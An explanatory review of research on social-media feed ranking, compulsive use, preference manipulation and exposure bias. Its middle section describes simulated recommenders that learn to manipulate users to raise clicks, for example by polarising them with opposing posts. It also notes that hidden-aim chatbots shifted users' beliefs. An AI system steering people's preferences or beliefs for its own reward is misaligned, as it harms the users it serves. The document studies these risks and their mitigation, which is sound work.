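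Researchers rebuilt X's 2023 ranker in a simulation to test what a different ranking formula would do, and adjusted it until the numbers of replies resembled the real ones. As a check, they compared the simulated exposure with X's view counts. Low-credibility tweets received 22.1% of the simulated exposure and 20.6% of the real views.

In Li and Gao's *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?*, the average low-credibility tweet got only about a third as many views as the average high-credibility one. They argue, more narrowly than the title suggests, that the additive formula gives low-credibility tweets more exposure than they would get if thoughtful reactions were required.

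Changing the weights did little to help. Li and Gao tried 2,083 combinations, and 74.3% of them increased exposure to low-credibility tweets relative to high-credibility ones. The weights X published in August 2026 made no significant difference. The most effective combination gave all the weight to quote-tweets, which would produce a very different feed.

They propose a threshold instead:

S = S_add × σ((S_slow − θ)/c)

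S_add is the ordinary weighted sum, and S_slow is the part of it that comes from replies and quote-tweets. The function σ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1, θ is the threshold, and c determines how gradually the penalty sets in. A tweet exactly at the threshold keeps half its score, one far above it keeps nearly all of it, and one far below it keeps very little.

In the simulation, this rule cut low-credibility tweets' share of exposure by about 3% to 8%, depending on the threshold, with no loss of predicted engagement. These cuts are relative, so the largest would reduce a 20% share to a little over 18%. The most obvious change to the weights, ignoring likes and retweets, achieved only 6.9% of the rule's effect.

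The threshold does not detect falsehoods. Li and Gao had a language model rate the claims in 400 tweets, and the threshold demoted the misleading ones slightly less than the rest. The same was true of tweets that X users had flagged through Community Notes, the site's crowd-sourced fact-checks. This may be because people reply to misleading tweets to correct them.

Replies may also not be thoughtful in the sense the theory needs. In the study by Epstein and colleagues, the posts people liked and reposted matched their stated values reasonably well, with correlations between 0.22 and 0.41. For replies, the correlation was 0.06 among Republicans and −0.07 among Democrats, which is consistent with people often replying to argue. Replies made up only 6.8% of the recorded reactions, so this result rests on few cases. Still, it agrees with X's complaint that ranking by predicted replies had filled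 feeds with ragebait, and a rule that demands replies could make that worse.

The simulation reconstructs the 2023 system with four kinds of reaction, and its users and ranker do not adapt to the new rule. Its results are a good reason to run a trial on a real platform, but the effect on X today could be quite different in size.

### Compulsive use

People can want to watch each video and still regret how long they spent watching. In *Digital Addiction*, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2022) measured this kind of overuse with a randomised experiment on about 2,000 American adults. They tested for the two things economists mean by addiction: habit formation, in which using something now makes people use it more later, and self-control problems, in which people fail to cut down as they had planned.

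An app on participants' Android phones recorded their use of Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers. To test for habit, the researchers paid some people $2.50 for each hour they cut from their use over three weeks. Use fell by 56 minutes a day, or 39%. Six weeks after the payments ended, these people were still using the apps 12 minutes a day less than the control group.

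To test for self-control problems, the researchers let some participants set daily time limits on their own apps. The limits were optional and nobody was paid to use them, but 89% set them, and average use fell by 22 minutes a day over twelve weeks. Participants were also willing to pay an average of $4.20 to keep the feature for three more weeks, which they would have little reason to do if they could stop using the apps whenever they wanted.

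Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2026) revisit the experiment in a policy brief, *Digital addiction*. By combining the results with an economic model, they estimate that self-control problems account for 31% of use, or 48 minutes a day. The estimates varied widely between people, with less than ten minutes a day for 22% of participants and more than 100 minutes for 13%. When the researchers asked about phone use in general, 42% wanted no change.

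The experiment took place in 2020, early in the pandemic and before short videos had spread to every platform, and it included nobody under 18. It also reduced people's use of whole apps, so it can't show how much of the overuse came from ranking and how much from other features such as messages and notifications.

Two other studies changed the personalisation itself. In *For you vs. for everyone*, 88 TikTok users spent a week with their normal feed and then a week with a less personalised one. With the second feed, they opened the app less often, spent less time on it and reported more self-control, but enjoyed it less. In *Algorithm-driven Personalization and Digital Addiction* (2022), researchers paid users of Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok, either to turn off personalisation or to stop using the app for four weeks. Afterwards, those who had turned off personalisation used Douyin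 less than the control group and said they worked or studied more efficiently. Those who had stopped using the app returned to their usual level of use, and their mental health was worse. Personalisation seems to keep people watching, but it also adds some enjoyment.

A campaign to get people to go to bed shows how a recommender can make wrong inferences about late-night viewers. In spring 2022, one of China's largest short-video platforms had 28 celebrities record friendly messages telling viewers to go to sleep. Between 1 and 5 a.m., the recommender slightly boosted these videos for a random group of users until each had received one. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) compared 100,000 users from this group with 100,000 others. During the campaign week, late-night use rose by 14.75% and total use by 2.18%, and some of the increase lasted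 for weeks after the boost ended.

Luo and colleagues explain that people responded well to the videos, and the recommender then showed them more celebrity content. They see this partly as a correction, because the system had been giving some users less of it than they liked. That may be right, but the company was trying to reduce late-night viewing, and longer viewing doesn't show that people were glad they stayed up.

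In March 2026, a Los Angeles jury found that Meta and Google had negligently designed their platforms and awarded $6 million in damages. Allcott and colleagues describe the case as the first over social media addiction to reach trial, with thousands more pending.

### The case for trusting behaviour

People return to these feeds every day, which is some evidence that they value them. In the model by Kleinberg and colleagues, the reflective self decides whether to open the app, so a person who keeps coming back must get some value from it overall, if perhaps very little. Allcott and colleagues estimate that overuse costs American users about $20 billion a year, but they also cite estimates that a single platform gives its American users between $50 billion and more than $300 billion of value a year, beyond anything they pay. So people can be much better off for having a platform even if they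 use it more than they would like.

Return visits are weaker evidence if people come back out of habit, which the model leaves out, or because everyone they know is there. Allcott and colleagues cite research by Bursztyn and others which found that users valued their platforms when they considered only their own use, but that the total value was negative once the researchers counted the harm to people who stayed off. Someone may therefore sensibly keep an account and still wish the platform didn't exist.

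Stated wishes are also imperfect evidence, because people may tell a researcher what they think they ought to want. Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia (2026), in *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation*, tried to get around this by asking 20 Americans aged 18 to 24 to put together a news feed for an invented person. All 20 had said they wanted high-quality news but had engaged with posts from unreliable sources. The feeds they built relied on better sources than a feed designed for engagement, but also included entertaining posts. The researchers excluded people whose stated wishes matched their behaviour, so the study can't show how common a mismatch is.

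People also find it hard to describe a good feed in advance, so a platform that simply did what they first asked for would often disappoint them. In *Social Media Feed Elicitation*, Popowski, Wu and colleagues (2026) asked 400 people to describe in writing the feed they wanted on Bluesky, a social network that allows custom feeds. A language model then interviewed some of them about details people tend to overlook, such as how much sarcasm they would accept in a humorous feed. Of those interviewed, 48% preferred the resulting feed to the one from their original description, and 29% preferred the original. Other participants got similar guidance but had to revise their descriptions on their own, and their new feeds were no more popular than their old ones.

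Companies can rank content using both engagement and survey answers. Milli and colleagues cite a workshop at which 18 experts from seven large platforms agreed that adding survey answers to a ranking can make users more likely to stay. But people answer surveys far less often than they click, so a model has much less survey data to learn from, and engagement still dominates the ranking.

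## Can a recommender learn to manipulate its users?

Clicks and survey answers both measure what people want now. If a feed gradually changes what people want, they may be satisfied with it partly because of that change. Some wants are easier to satisfy than others, so a recommender trained to increase engagement could learn to encourage the easier ones. Recommenders have done this in simulations, but whether it counts as manipulation depends on the definition.

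### Two accounts of manipulation

*Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) defines manipulation as influencing someone's decisions intentionally and covertly, by exploiting weaknesses in how they decide. The weakness may be common to most people, such as anchoring, or particular to one person, such as a private fear. An influence is covert if the person is unaware of it and couldn't easily discover it. Persuasion and coercion differ from manipulation because people usually know when someone is giving them reasons or taking away their options. On this account, a psychiatrist can advertise on a health website without manipulating anyone, but it would be manipulative to show the same advertisement only to people who seem depressed, at the hours when they feel worst.

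Susser and colleagues argue that the harm of manipulation lies in how a person reaches a decision, whatever the result. In their view, secretly steering a friend towards healthier food still does some harm, though the benefit may justify it. *Autonomy and online manipulation*, a reply to their article, argues that manipulation can leave a person's autonomy intact, so researchers must test for a loss of autonomy instead of assuming it.

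*Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) considers software that might manipulate people without its designers intending it to. The paper discusses four criteria that a definition of manipulation could include, but doesn't settle on a definition.

| Criterion | Question | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Incentive | Does influencing the person increase the system's reward in training? | A system may never act on an incentive, or may influence people without one |
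| Intent | Does the system behave as if it were planning the influence? | Researchers have no agreed test for planning |
| Covertness | Is the person unaware of the influence? | People may know that a system is choosing for them but not how |
| Harm | Would the person have been better off without it? | People disagree about which changes are harmful |

"Intent" here implies nothing about whether the software has a mind, and it doesn't excuse the designers. Susser and colleagues write about manipulation by people, mainly advertisers, so their account doesn't clearly cover a feed that manipulates users without anyone having planned it. Cardiff University's *Types of Social Influence and Manipulation Without Intention* suggests looking instead at non-accidental influence, even if nobody intended it. A recommender's influence on clicks would qualify, because its training rewards it for increasing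 them.

### Three hard cases

Suppose a music feed introduces Ben to jazz, and after a few months he loves it. His preferences have changed without him noticing, and the service may gain if jazz fans listen for longer. But he hasn't obviously lost anything, and if he came to like jazz by listening and enjoying it, the feed exploited no weakness. Neither account gives a strong reason to call this manipulation. Susser and colleagues might judge it differently if the feed had played jazz whenever Ben was too tired to skip it, even if he was glad to have come to like it.

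Suppose a news feed makes Ben angrier about politics, and his clicks become easier to predict. The company gains, most people would say that Ben is worse off, and he sees the angry posts but not why he is getting them. Intent is harder to judge. If the company knows about the effect and does nothing, both accounts plausibly apply. If nobody knows, the account from Susser and colleagues is hard to apply. Under the criteria from Carroll, Chan and colleagues, it would matter whether the software selected the posts for their later effect on Ben or only because he was likely to click on them that day.

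The third case is Ana, who watches short videos at midnight when she would rather be asleep. Her feed exploits a weakness, her existing habit, without changing her preferences. She would agree that it harms her, but she knows what is happening. Carroll, Chan and colleagues use "coercion" for influence that a person notices but doesn't accept. But they also describe coercion as leaving someone only one acceptable option, and Ana can close the app. Cases like hers are one reason some philosophers deny that manipulation has to be hidden. They define it as influence by someone careless about how it works on the other person.

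A feed can therefore change people's preferences without manipulating them, as with jazz, and may manipulate someone whose preferences stay the same, as with Ana. Counting every significant change in preference as manipulation would avoid these judgements, but it would also include a program that gave someone a taste for mathematics. The technical research mostly studies preference shifts, which are easier to express mathematically, and leaves open which of them are bad.

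### How the incentive arises

In an invented example, a recommender shows Ana one post in each of five sessions and earns a point whenever she clicks. The chance that she clicks on a neutral news post is always 0.4. The chance that she clicks on a post written to provoke outrage is 0.3 the first time she sees one, but seeing it makes her want more, and the chance is 0.7 from then on.

| Session | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Expected clicks |
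|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always news | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 2.0 |
| Always outrage | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 3.1 |

A system that looks one step ahead compares 0.4 with 0.3 and shows news. Since Ana never sees outrage, it makes the same comparison in every later session and always shows news. A system that plans ahead shows outrage, giving up 0.1 of a click in the first session to gain 0.3 in each of the other four. Planning over two sessions is enough, because outrage gets 1.0 clicks in that time and news gets 0.8.

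This system's goal is defined only in terms of clicks, and nobody programmed it to make Ana angry. The calculation would be the same if the second kind of post were about jazz.

The one-step system protects Ana only until she comes across outrage some other way. If a friend sends her an outrage post before the first session, the system will compare 0.7 with 0.4 and show her outrage all five times.

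Reinforcement learning trains software by trial and error to plan ahead and collect as much reward as possible over many steps. *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (Kasirzadeh and Evans, 2021) uses a causal diagram to show where the incentive to manipulate users comes from. A recommendation can change a user's interests, those interests affect later clicks, and the clicks determine the reward. A system that maximises long-run reward can therefore gain by changing users' interests, even though it never observes them.

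In one example, two students have clicked on the same three articles about student politics, one out of interest in politics and the other because friends appear in the photographs. The recommender has identical records for both, but an article about national politics will probably appeal only to the first. The data therefore don't show the interests that designers might want to protect, so designers can't simply instruct the system not to change those interests.

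### Drift without planning

*Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) shows why using only one-step systems, which do not plan ahead, may not remove the incentive to manipulate users. Auto-induced distributional shift is a change in the data that an algorithm's own behaviour causes. With a recommender, existing users may develop new interests, or some kinds of user may leave while others stay.

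Suppose a company compares two one-step systems over Ana's five sessions. The first predicts her clicks correctly, shows news and gets 2.0 clicks on average. Because of a fault, the second puts the chance of a first click on outrage at 0.45 instead of 0.3, so it shows outrage and gets 3.1 clicks on average. The company keeps the second system and builds the next version from it. By selecting on results over five sessions, the company has chosen the system that changed Ana, even though neither system plans ahead.

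Krueger and colleagues tested this idea with a simple game in which a learner can cooperate or defect in each round. Cooperating lowers the current round's reward by half a point but raises the next round's by a full point. They trained learners to maximise only the current round's reward. Such learners should always defect, and under ordinary training they nearly always did. The researchers then added population-based training, an outer loop that runs many learners side by side and repeatedly replaces the worst-performing fifth with copies of the best-performing fifth. In large populations, the learners often cooperated, although each was still trained to maximise only the current round's reward.

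One type of short-sighted learner failed even without the outer loop. In three of five runs, it kept cooperating 80% to 90% of the time. It tended to repeat its last action, so its cooperative moves often followed other cooperative moves, and it credited the current move with a reward earned by the previous one.

The researchers also built a toy news recommender in which showing people an article always made them more interested in its topic, and users visited less often if the site served their interests badly. Preferences would therefore drift whatever the training method. With the outer loop, the recommender learned more quickly to predict clicks, but the audience and its interests also changed faster, and the interests changed more overall. After a few hundred steps, the audience typically consisted of a single type of user.

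Rotating the learners between separate copies of the environment, so that none benefited from its own earlier actions, largely solved the problem in the simple game but did not work well in the news simulation.

Population-based training selects more aggressively than most companies' tuning because it copies whole models many times during a single training run. But Carroll, Chan and colleagues think that ordinary cycles of retraining and adjusting settings might push in the same direction. The strength of that effect probably depends on what the company measures and how long each test lasts; a one-day test of Ana's two systems, for example, would have favoured the news.

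### A simulated recommender that polarises people

Kasirzadeh and Evans tested whether a planning system would find such a strategy by itself. Their simulated recommender made 30 recommendations to each user, choosing a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source each time, and earned a point per click. It had data on how often it had recommended each source and how often the user had clicked, but not on the user's politics.

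There were five kinds of user. A "strong left" user, for example, began with a 40% chance of clicking on a left-wing post and a 10% chance of clicking on a post of any other kind. The researchers assumed that posts from the opposing side make partisans more partisan. Whenever a left-wing user received a right-wing post, the user's chance of clicking on left-wing posts was multiplied by a random factor that averaged more than 1, up to a limit of 75%. Right-wing users reacted the same way to left-wing posts, and centrists did not react. The researchers simplified this assumption from research on social media users.

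The recommender trained with Q-learning, a form of reinforcement learning that estimates the future reward from each option in each situation and corrects the estimates through experience. With left-wing users, it learned a three-phase strategy. For roughly the first quarter of the recommendations, it mostly showed centrist and left-wing posts, which revealed the user's politics. In the second quarter, it mostly showed right-wing posts, though these users rarely clicked on them. In the second half, it mostly showed left-wing posts, which by then attracted more clicks. It did the reverse with right-wing users and showed centrists what they already liked. It also used the strategy on users with click probabilities that were not in its training.

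Kasirzadeh and Evans call this "user tampering". By their definition, a system exploits user tampering if, in at least one situation, it makes a different recommendation than it would have made after the same training in a world where recommendations couldn't change preferences. This test is precise in a simulation, where researchers can switch off the effect of recommendations on preferences. Like the arithmetic in Ana's example, it would also apply to a system that had learned to create jazz fans.

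A much simpler policy earned about as many clicks as the polarising strategy. It recommended sources at random for the first third of the session, then stuck with whichever had done best. Kasirzadeh and Evans find this worrying because training led to the polarising strategy every time, even though a less harmful one was nearly as good. The result also suggests that a company might lose few clicks by avoiding the polarising strategy. But the simple policy was not entirely harmless, since its random phase would have included about three posts from the opposing side, and such posts also polarised users.

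The result depends entirely on the assumed reaction to opposing posts. If such posts had made the simulated users less partisan, the recommender would have had no incentive to devote a quarter of the session to them. The simulation shows that an ordinary learning algorithm can find and use such an effect, but it provides no evidence of whether real people react this way or how strongly.

In that experiment, polarisation was a by-product of seeking clicks. *Explicit User Manipulation in Reinforcement Learning Based Recommender Systems* (Sparr, 2022), a master's thesis, simulated systems whose reward was designed to encourage shifts in political belief. An operator who did this would clearly satisfy the criterion of intent. Sparr presents it as a possible future use and does not try to show that any platform does it.

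### Predicting and penalising preference shifts

Ideally, a company would discover such effects before releasing a new recommender. In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) propose a way to do this using records that platforms already have.

The method forecasts how users' preferences would change under a recommender that no real person has used. The researchers first train a model on logs of what each user saw and chose, to estimate the user's preferences at each step. Preferences can't be observed directly, so the researchers assume a rule for how preferences produce choices, and the model learns the preferences that would best explain the logged choices under that rule. To test a new recommender, they have it make a recommendation to a simulated user, use the model to predict the user's choice, add that choice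 to the user's history and repeat.

The researchers next decide which changes in preferences are acceptable. They define a few "safe shifts" that they are fairly willing to trust and treat large departures from them as suspect, instead of trying to list every harmful change. One safe shift is for preferences to stay as they were at the start. Another is for them to change as they would if the user saw random recommendations, which the researchers call "natural preference shifts".

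They then train the recommender to maximise a sum with three parts:

V = Σₜ (xₜ·uₜ + xₜ·u₀ + xₜ·nₜ)

Here xₜ is the item the user chooses at step t, uₜ is the user's preferences then, u₀ is their initial preferences, and nₜ is what their preferences would have been with random recommendations. Each product measures how well the item suits the preferences in it. A system that taught Ben to enjoy outrage posts would score well on the first part, but badly on the other two if he would have disliked the posts at the start or after random recommendations.

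The researchers tested this on simulated users, whose true preferences they could check. They represented each user's taste as a direction on a circle and started everyone close to the same point. Following a theory from economics, they assumed that people drift towards tastes they expect to be easy to satisfy, based on what the feed has shown them. Users whose tastes lay in some parts of the circle chose less randomly, which made them more rewarding to serve. The researchers deliberately chose a set-up in which a planning system would act on its incentive to shift users' tastes.

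| Average score, by the preferences used to judge the choices | One-step | Planning | One-step with penalty | Planning with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current preferences | 5.71 | 7.49 | 6.20 | 5.28 |
| Initial preferences | 1.99 | −0.08 | 3.61 | 6.21 |
| Preferences under random recommendations | 2.01 | −1.09 | 3.10 | 4.57 |
| **Total (from unrounded scores)** | **9.69** | **6.33** | **12.90** | **16.05** |

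The planning system drove nearly everyone's tastes to one part of the circle. It produced the most engagement, but its users ended up choosing things they would not have liked at the start. The one-step system caused a weaker version of the same drift. With the penalty, the planning system caused preference shifts that were much closer to the safe ones.

Engagement fell from 7.49 to 5.28, or about 30%. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues describe this loss as slight, but few companies would accept it voluntarily. The penalised planner's engagement was only about 8% below that of the ordinary one-step system, so the loss looks much smaller for a company whose system doesn't already plan ahead.

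These scores come from recommenders trained directly on the simulated users. When the penalised planner instead trained on the model learned from logs, as a real company would probably have to do, it scored 15.52, almost as much as before. The learned model overestimated the score of the planner without a penalty, at 8.91 instead of the true 6.33, but still ranked it below the penalised one. The researchers had 10,000 short histories from fairly simple simulated users. They expect real preferences to be more complicated and to require much more data, partly because people's tastes also depend on their beliefs about the world.

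### Which changes are natural?

A penalty for shifting users' preferences needs a baseline, and every choice is open to objection. If the baseline is a user's initial preferences, the penalty applies to all learning, including when a feed gets a user interested in jazz or helps a gambler lose interest in betting. Krueger and colleagues distinguish between a system with no incentive to change people and one with an incentive to keep them as they are. A penalty based on initial preferences creates the second kind, which, if powerful, might work against changes that people want for themselves.

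The researchers use random recommendations as a rough substitute for having no recommender. Random recommendations allow some change in people's tastes, but nobody's tastes naturally develop through a random selection of everything on YouTube. Carroll, Chan and colleagues list other possible baselines, including a chronological feed, a competitor's recommender and no platform at all. Each might change the same person's tastes differently. If people became more politically extreme under the chosen baseline, the penalty would favour feeds that made them more extreme too.

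Companies could instead ask people how they would like to change. Facebook might ask users how much time they want to spend on the site next month, or ask them after a change whether they approve of it. Carroll, Chan and colleagues think this is promising because it relies on people's own judgement. But someone whose feed has made them angrier may approve of being angrier, so answers given before the change are probably a safer guide. Companies may also have little reason to ask these questions, or act on the answers, if doing so would reduce their income.

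### Evidence from real platforms

In 2022, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues wrote that nobody had yet measured how far undesirable or manipulative preference shifts occur in practice. The simulations therefore show a possible mechanism, but can't establish that it operates in any deployed recommender. Platforms have had to demote clickbait and angry posts, which fits the idea that their systems had learned to exploit people's reactions. It also fits a simpler explanation, that people posted more of this material because it was popular.

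Commercial recommenders are now less likely to look only at the next click, which weakens one of the sceptics' arguments against the risk of manipulation. *RecoMind* (2025) compares a reinforcement-learning system with one that looked a single step ahead, in a test on 40 million users of a video platform. The reinforcement-learning system increased the number of videos watched by 8.85%, and the number watched for at least ten seconds by 15.81%. But it planned only within a single session, so it had little opportunity to change users' lasting tastes, and it may simply have put the videos in a better order.

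Other companies optimise for longer-term goals. *Reinforce Lifelong Interaction Value of User-Author Pairs for Large-Scale Recommendation Systems* (2025) describes a reinforcement-learning system on the Chinese video app Kuaishou, designed to build lasting relationships between viewers and creators. In a test on 20% of users in late 2024, it raised average watch time by 0.131% and weekly retention by 0.021%.

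*A Long-term Value Prediction Framework In Video Ranking* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes reinforcement learning as resource-intensive and unstable in industrial systems. For the shopping app Taobao, the researchers instead train the ranker to predict how much of a video creator's content a viewer will watch over seven days. This avoids reinforcement learning but may not remove the incentive to manipulate users. In Ana's example, a model that accurately predicted her clicks over all five sessions would also rank outrage higher, with 3.1 expected clicks against 2.0.

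Pinterest, where people collect images called Pins, uses a similar method. *Save, Revisit, Retain* (2025) describes how the company trained its ranking to predict whether people would return to Pins they had saved. In a two-month test with about 12 million users in each group, clicks on saved Pins that people revisited rose by 0.95% to 1.42%.

*Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (Wang, Ryzner and colleagues, 2026) describes a broader version that Pinterest has deployed in its home feed, search, related Pins and notifications. Return visits are too rare and too delayed to train on directly, so the engineers looked for behaviour within a session that predicted them. One of the best predictors was going deeper into a "rabbit hole", their term for the chain of related Pins that opens when someone taps on a Pin. Rewarding actions further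 along this chain raised the number of weekly users by about 0.1%.

Another of Pinterest's rewards is similar to the jazz case. The engineers doubled the weight of training examples in which someone engaged with a Pin unlike any of their established interests. In a live test, the share of weekly users who engaged with two or more kinds of interest rose by 0.18%. Pinterest deliberately trained the recommender to widen people's interests because doing so should bring them back more often. The same reward would apply to any new interest that kept people on the site, not only to ones few would object to, such as pottery.

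None of these tests measured preferences separately from behaviour on the platform, so people may have clicked on different things only because they saw different things. The small gains in retention might mean that real preferences are hard to move. Outside the simulations, people have friends, jobs and other sources of news, and they don't change by a fixed amount each time they see a post. But the gains might be small because the systems were already well tuned, and a small average change can include large changes in a few people.

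There is better evidence that chatbots with a hidden aim can change people's beliefs. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) cites research in which chatbots with hidden incentives measurably shifted users' beliefs in the short term during everyday conversations about advice. A chatbot can write an argument for one person and respond to their objections, whereas a recommender can only choose among things that others have made.

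Experiments have shown that recommender rankings steer single choices. A randomised experiment on X has also tested whether its feed changes political opinions. Holtz's Spotify experiment on podcasts came closer to measuring preferences, because its effects seemed to spread to other parts of the app. Even a lasting change in taste would not show that the system had learned to cause it. To test that, a company could randomly assign users to a one-step or a long-horizon ranker for several months, then give both groups the same feed and compare what they choose. But Carroll, Chan and colleagues point out that a company has little reason to permit research that might damage its reputation.

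## Whose content and which groups does ranking favour?

Ranking affects creators as well as users, because only one item at a time can take the top place. Popularity bias is the tendency to recommend already popular items more than users' tastes warrant. Group bias gives some groups of creators less exposure than others, or shows some groups of users worse options, such as lower-paid jobs. Political bias shows people more content from one side than from another. These biases can overlap. For example, a party with famous politicians may gain from popularity bias even if the software takes no account of politics.

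Judging exposure unfair requires a definition of a fair share. Suppose that songs in a local language make up 10% of a streaming service's catalogue, that listeners choose them 25% of the time when songs are listed in random order, and that 40% of listeners speak the language at home. The songs' fair share of recommendations is 10% if it should match supply, 25% if it should match demand, and 40% if it should match the listener population.

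### How a small lead grows

Suppose two equally good songs have 11 and 10 plays. A recommender that ranks by plays puts the leader in the top slot, which receives 90% of the next 1,000 plays. The leader finishes with 911 plays and the other song with 110. A model retrained on these figures would treat the leader as about eight times as popular, although the difference is mostly due to the songs' positions on the page.

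If one early listener had played the other song instead, the starting and final counts would both have been swapped. If each song had been in the top slot half the time, they would have finished with about 511 and 510.

Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006) tested a similar process on real people in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*. On their website, 14,341 visitors could listen to 48 songs by unknown bands and download the ones they liked. Some visitors saw only the names of the songs and bands. Others also saw how often earlier visitors had downloaded each song. The researchers split these visitors into eight separate "worlds", each with its own counts starting from zero, so they could watch the same market develop eight times.

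The most popular song differed between worlds. "Lockdown", by the band 52metro, came first in one and 40th in another, and it ranked 26th among visitors who saw no download counts. Success was also more unequal when people could see the counts. Both the differences between worlds and the inequality were greater in a second experiment, where the website listed songs in order of downloads instead of arranging them in a grid. Quality still mattered, since the best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well. Visitors to the ordered list could see the counts as well as the ranking, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of position.

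Simulations can follow the feedback loop through many rounds of retraining. Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt (2018), in *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility*, found that a recommender trained on choices it had already influenced made users' behaviour more alike without serving them better.

*On the Sustainability of Fairness and Bias Interventions in Recommender Systems*, by Holzleitner, Leitner and Jannach, reports a newer simulation with eight algorithms and four datasets of real film, music and product ratings. In each round, every user received 30 recommendations, picked one at random and rated it, usually highly. The algorithms then retrained on the enlarged data.

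These users chose at random from their 30 items, so any growing concentration on popular items came from what the algorithms offered. In the product data, 8,485 users each added one rating per round, spread over 8,462 items. The average popularity of a recommended item would have risen by about one rating per round if the recommendations had been random, but it rose markedly faster.

Diversity fell in most of the simulations, but NeuMF, a neural network, steadily increased it on the smallest set of film ratings. Another algorithm, RP3β, increased it at first on the product data, before a slow decline. iALS, which became the most accurate algorithm, avoided the most popular items, but on two of the four datasets it also almost never recommended the most obscure ones. The simulated users could find items only through the recommender. The feedback loop is probably weaker for real listeners,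 who also hear songs on the radio and from friends.

Field experiments give mixed results too, partly because they use different baselines. In the Canadian retail test that Lee and Hosanagar analysed, recommendations made total sales less diverse than having no recommendations. Sales of niche products rose, but sales of popular ones rose more, so niche products lost market share. Individual shoppers could buy a wider variety of products while total sales became more concentrated, because the recommendations led many shoppers to the same new products.

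Holtz's Spotify experiment found the reverse. Personalised podcast recommendations made listening about 6% more diverse across all listeners but about 11.5% less diverse for the average listener. The comparison group saw podcasts that were popular with people of a similar age and gender, so the baseline was close to a bestseller list. Pappalardo and colleagues classify studies by whether they measure diversity for individuals, for items or for the whole system. This distinction helps explain why seemingly conflicting results can all be correct.

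### Bias between groups of people

A recommender that learns from behaviour can learn prejudices that people would reject if they stopped to think. In a laboratory experiment reported in *Automating Automaticity*, Agan, Davenport and colleagues (2023) found that an algorithm trained on quick, automatic choices tended to be more biased than one trained on deliberate choices.

They then audited two parts of Facebook. People react to posts in the News Feed fairly automatically, but think more about whom to add as a friend. In the News Feed, white Americans were less likely to see posts by their Black friends, and Muslims in India were less likely to see posts by their Hindu friends. The researchers detected no such bias in friend suggestions. The two systems differ in other ways, so the audit alone can't prove that automatic behaviour was the cause, but its findings are consistent with the laboratory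 result.

Job advertising is the best-documented case of unequal treatment of users. For *Discrimination through Optimization* (2019), Ali, Sapiezynski and colleagues bought job advertisements on Facebook, all with the same target audience. The advertisements for lumber work reached an audience that was 90% male and 72% white, while those for supermarket cashiers reached one that was 85% female. The researchers had not requested these differences, which arose when Facebook's software selected which members of the target audience would see each advertisement.

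Facebook might have been responding to differences in qualifications. Imana, Korolova and Heidemann tested this in *Auditing for Discrimination in Algorithms Delivering Job Ads* (2021) by pairing jobs with similar requirements but different proportions of men and women. For example, they advertised for drivers at Domino's, where most drivers are men, and at Instacart, a grocery service with more female drivers. Facebook showed the Domino's advertisement to a more male audience than the Instacart one, but LinkedIn did not in the same test.

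In February 2025 the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights ruled that Meta, which owns Facebook, had discriminated by gender in how it showed job advertisements. France's Defender of Rights, an official ombudsman, reached a similar conclusion that October. Neither decision is legally binding.

A recommender can be biased towards some groups even when people's race and gender are hidden from it. Pagan, Törnberg and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Recommenders Produce Demographic Inequality Through Content Preferences*, gave three language models 10,000 Twitter posts by 1,000 people who had described themselves in a survey. Each model picked ten posts to recommend from each batch of 100. In the simplest condition, the models received only the text of the posts, and the researchers compared the people whose posts were picked with those whose posts were not.

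Authors aged 65 and over gained 3.5 percentage points on average, while those aged 25 to 34 lost 2.7. Black authors lost between 1.6 and 2.7 points, depending on the model. Left-wing and right-wing authors gained, while centrist authors lost. The models strongly favoured posts about news and social issues, which made up 49% of posts by the oldest authors and 15% of posts by those aged 18 to 24. Adjusting for topic, length, tone and similar features reduced the typical group difference by only about a third.

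Most of the group differences grew when the models' input also included likes, retweets and follower counts. Adding the authors' race, age and other survey answers then changed little. With text alone, the models selected authors with an average of 57,000 followers, compared with 6,300 for those they passed over. The average for selected authors rose to about 116,000 when the input also included each post's likes and retweets. Popularity bias can therefore add to group bias if some groups start with larger audiences.

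The results also depended on the instructions. Older authors gained 11.5 points when the researchers asked for controversial posts but lost 1.7 when they asked for popular ones. The models had no information about a reader and received no feedback, so the findings apply more to services that ask a chatbot to choose posts than to a personalised ranker such as X's.

### Kyrgyz and Russian on YouTube

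Parents in Kyrgyzstan complained to researchers that YouTube was leading their children to speak Russian instead of Kyrgyz. *Empire Amplifier* (Escher, Yrysov and colleagues, 2026) tested the complaint with automated browsers running inside the country. Local students labelled the language of 10,741 videos by hand, because available software could not reliably recognise spoken Kyrgyz.

New users in the capital, Bishkek, saw about as many Kyrgyz videos as Russian ones. New users in Kochkor, a village in a region where only 0.06% of people are native Russian speakers, saw almost the same mix. Relative to the local population, the village's recommendations contained far too much Russian.

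Searches for things that interest children returned more results in Russian and fewer in Kyrgyz than searches for things that interest adults, even when the researchers used equal numbers of search terms in each language. Terms spelled the same in both languages, such as the names of Minecraft and Harry Potter, returned mostly Russian videos.

In another test, the browsers played ten children's videos in Kyrgyz and then followed recommendations for eight steps. By the end, YouTube was recommending more English videos, and more videos without words, than Kyrgyz ones. Browsers that had played Kyrgyz videos for adults kept getting mostly Kyrgyz. The recommendations that followed children's videos therefore drifted away from Kyrgyz, but not specifically towards Russian.

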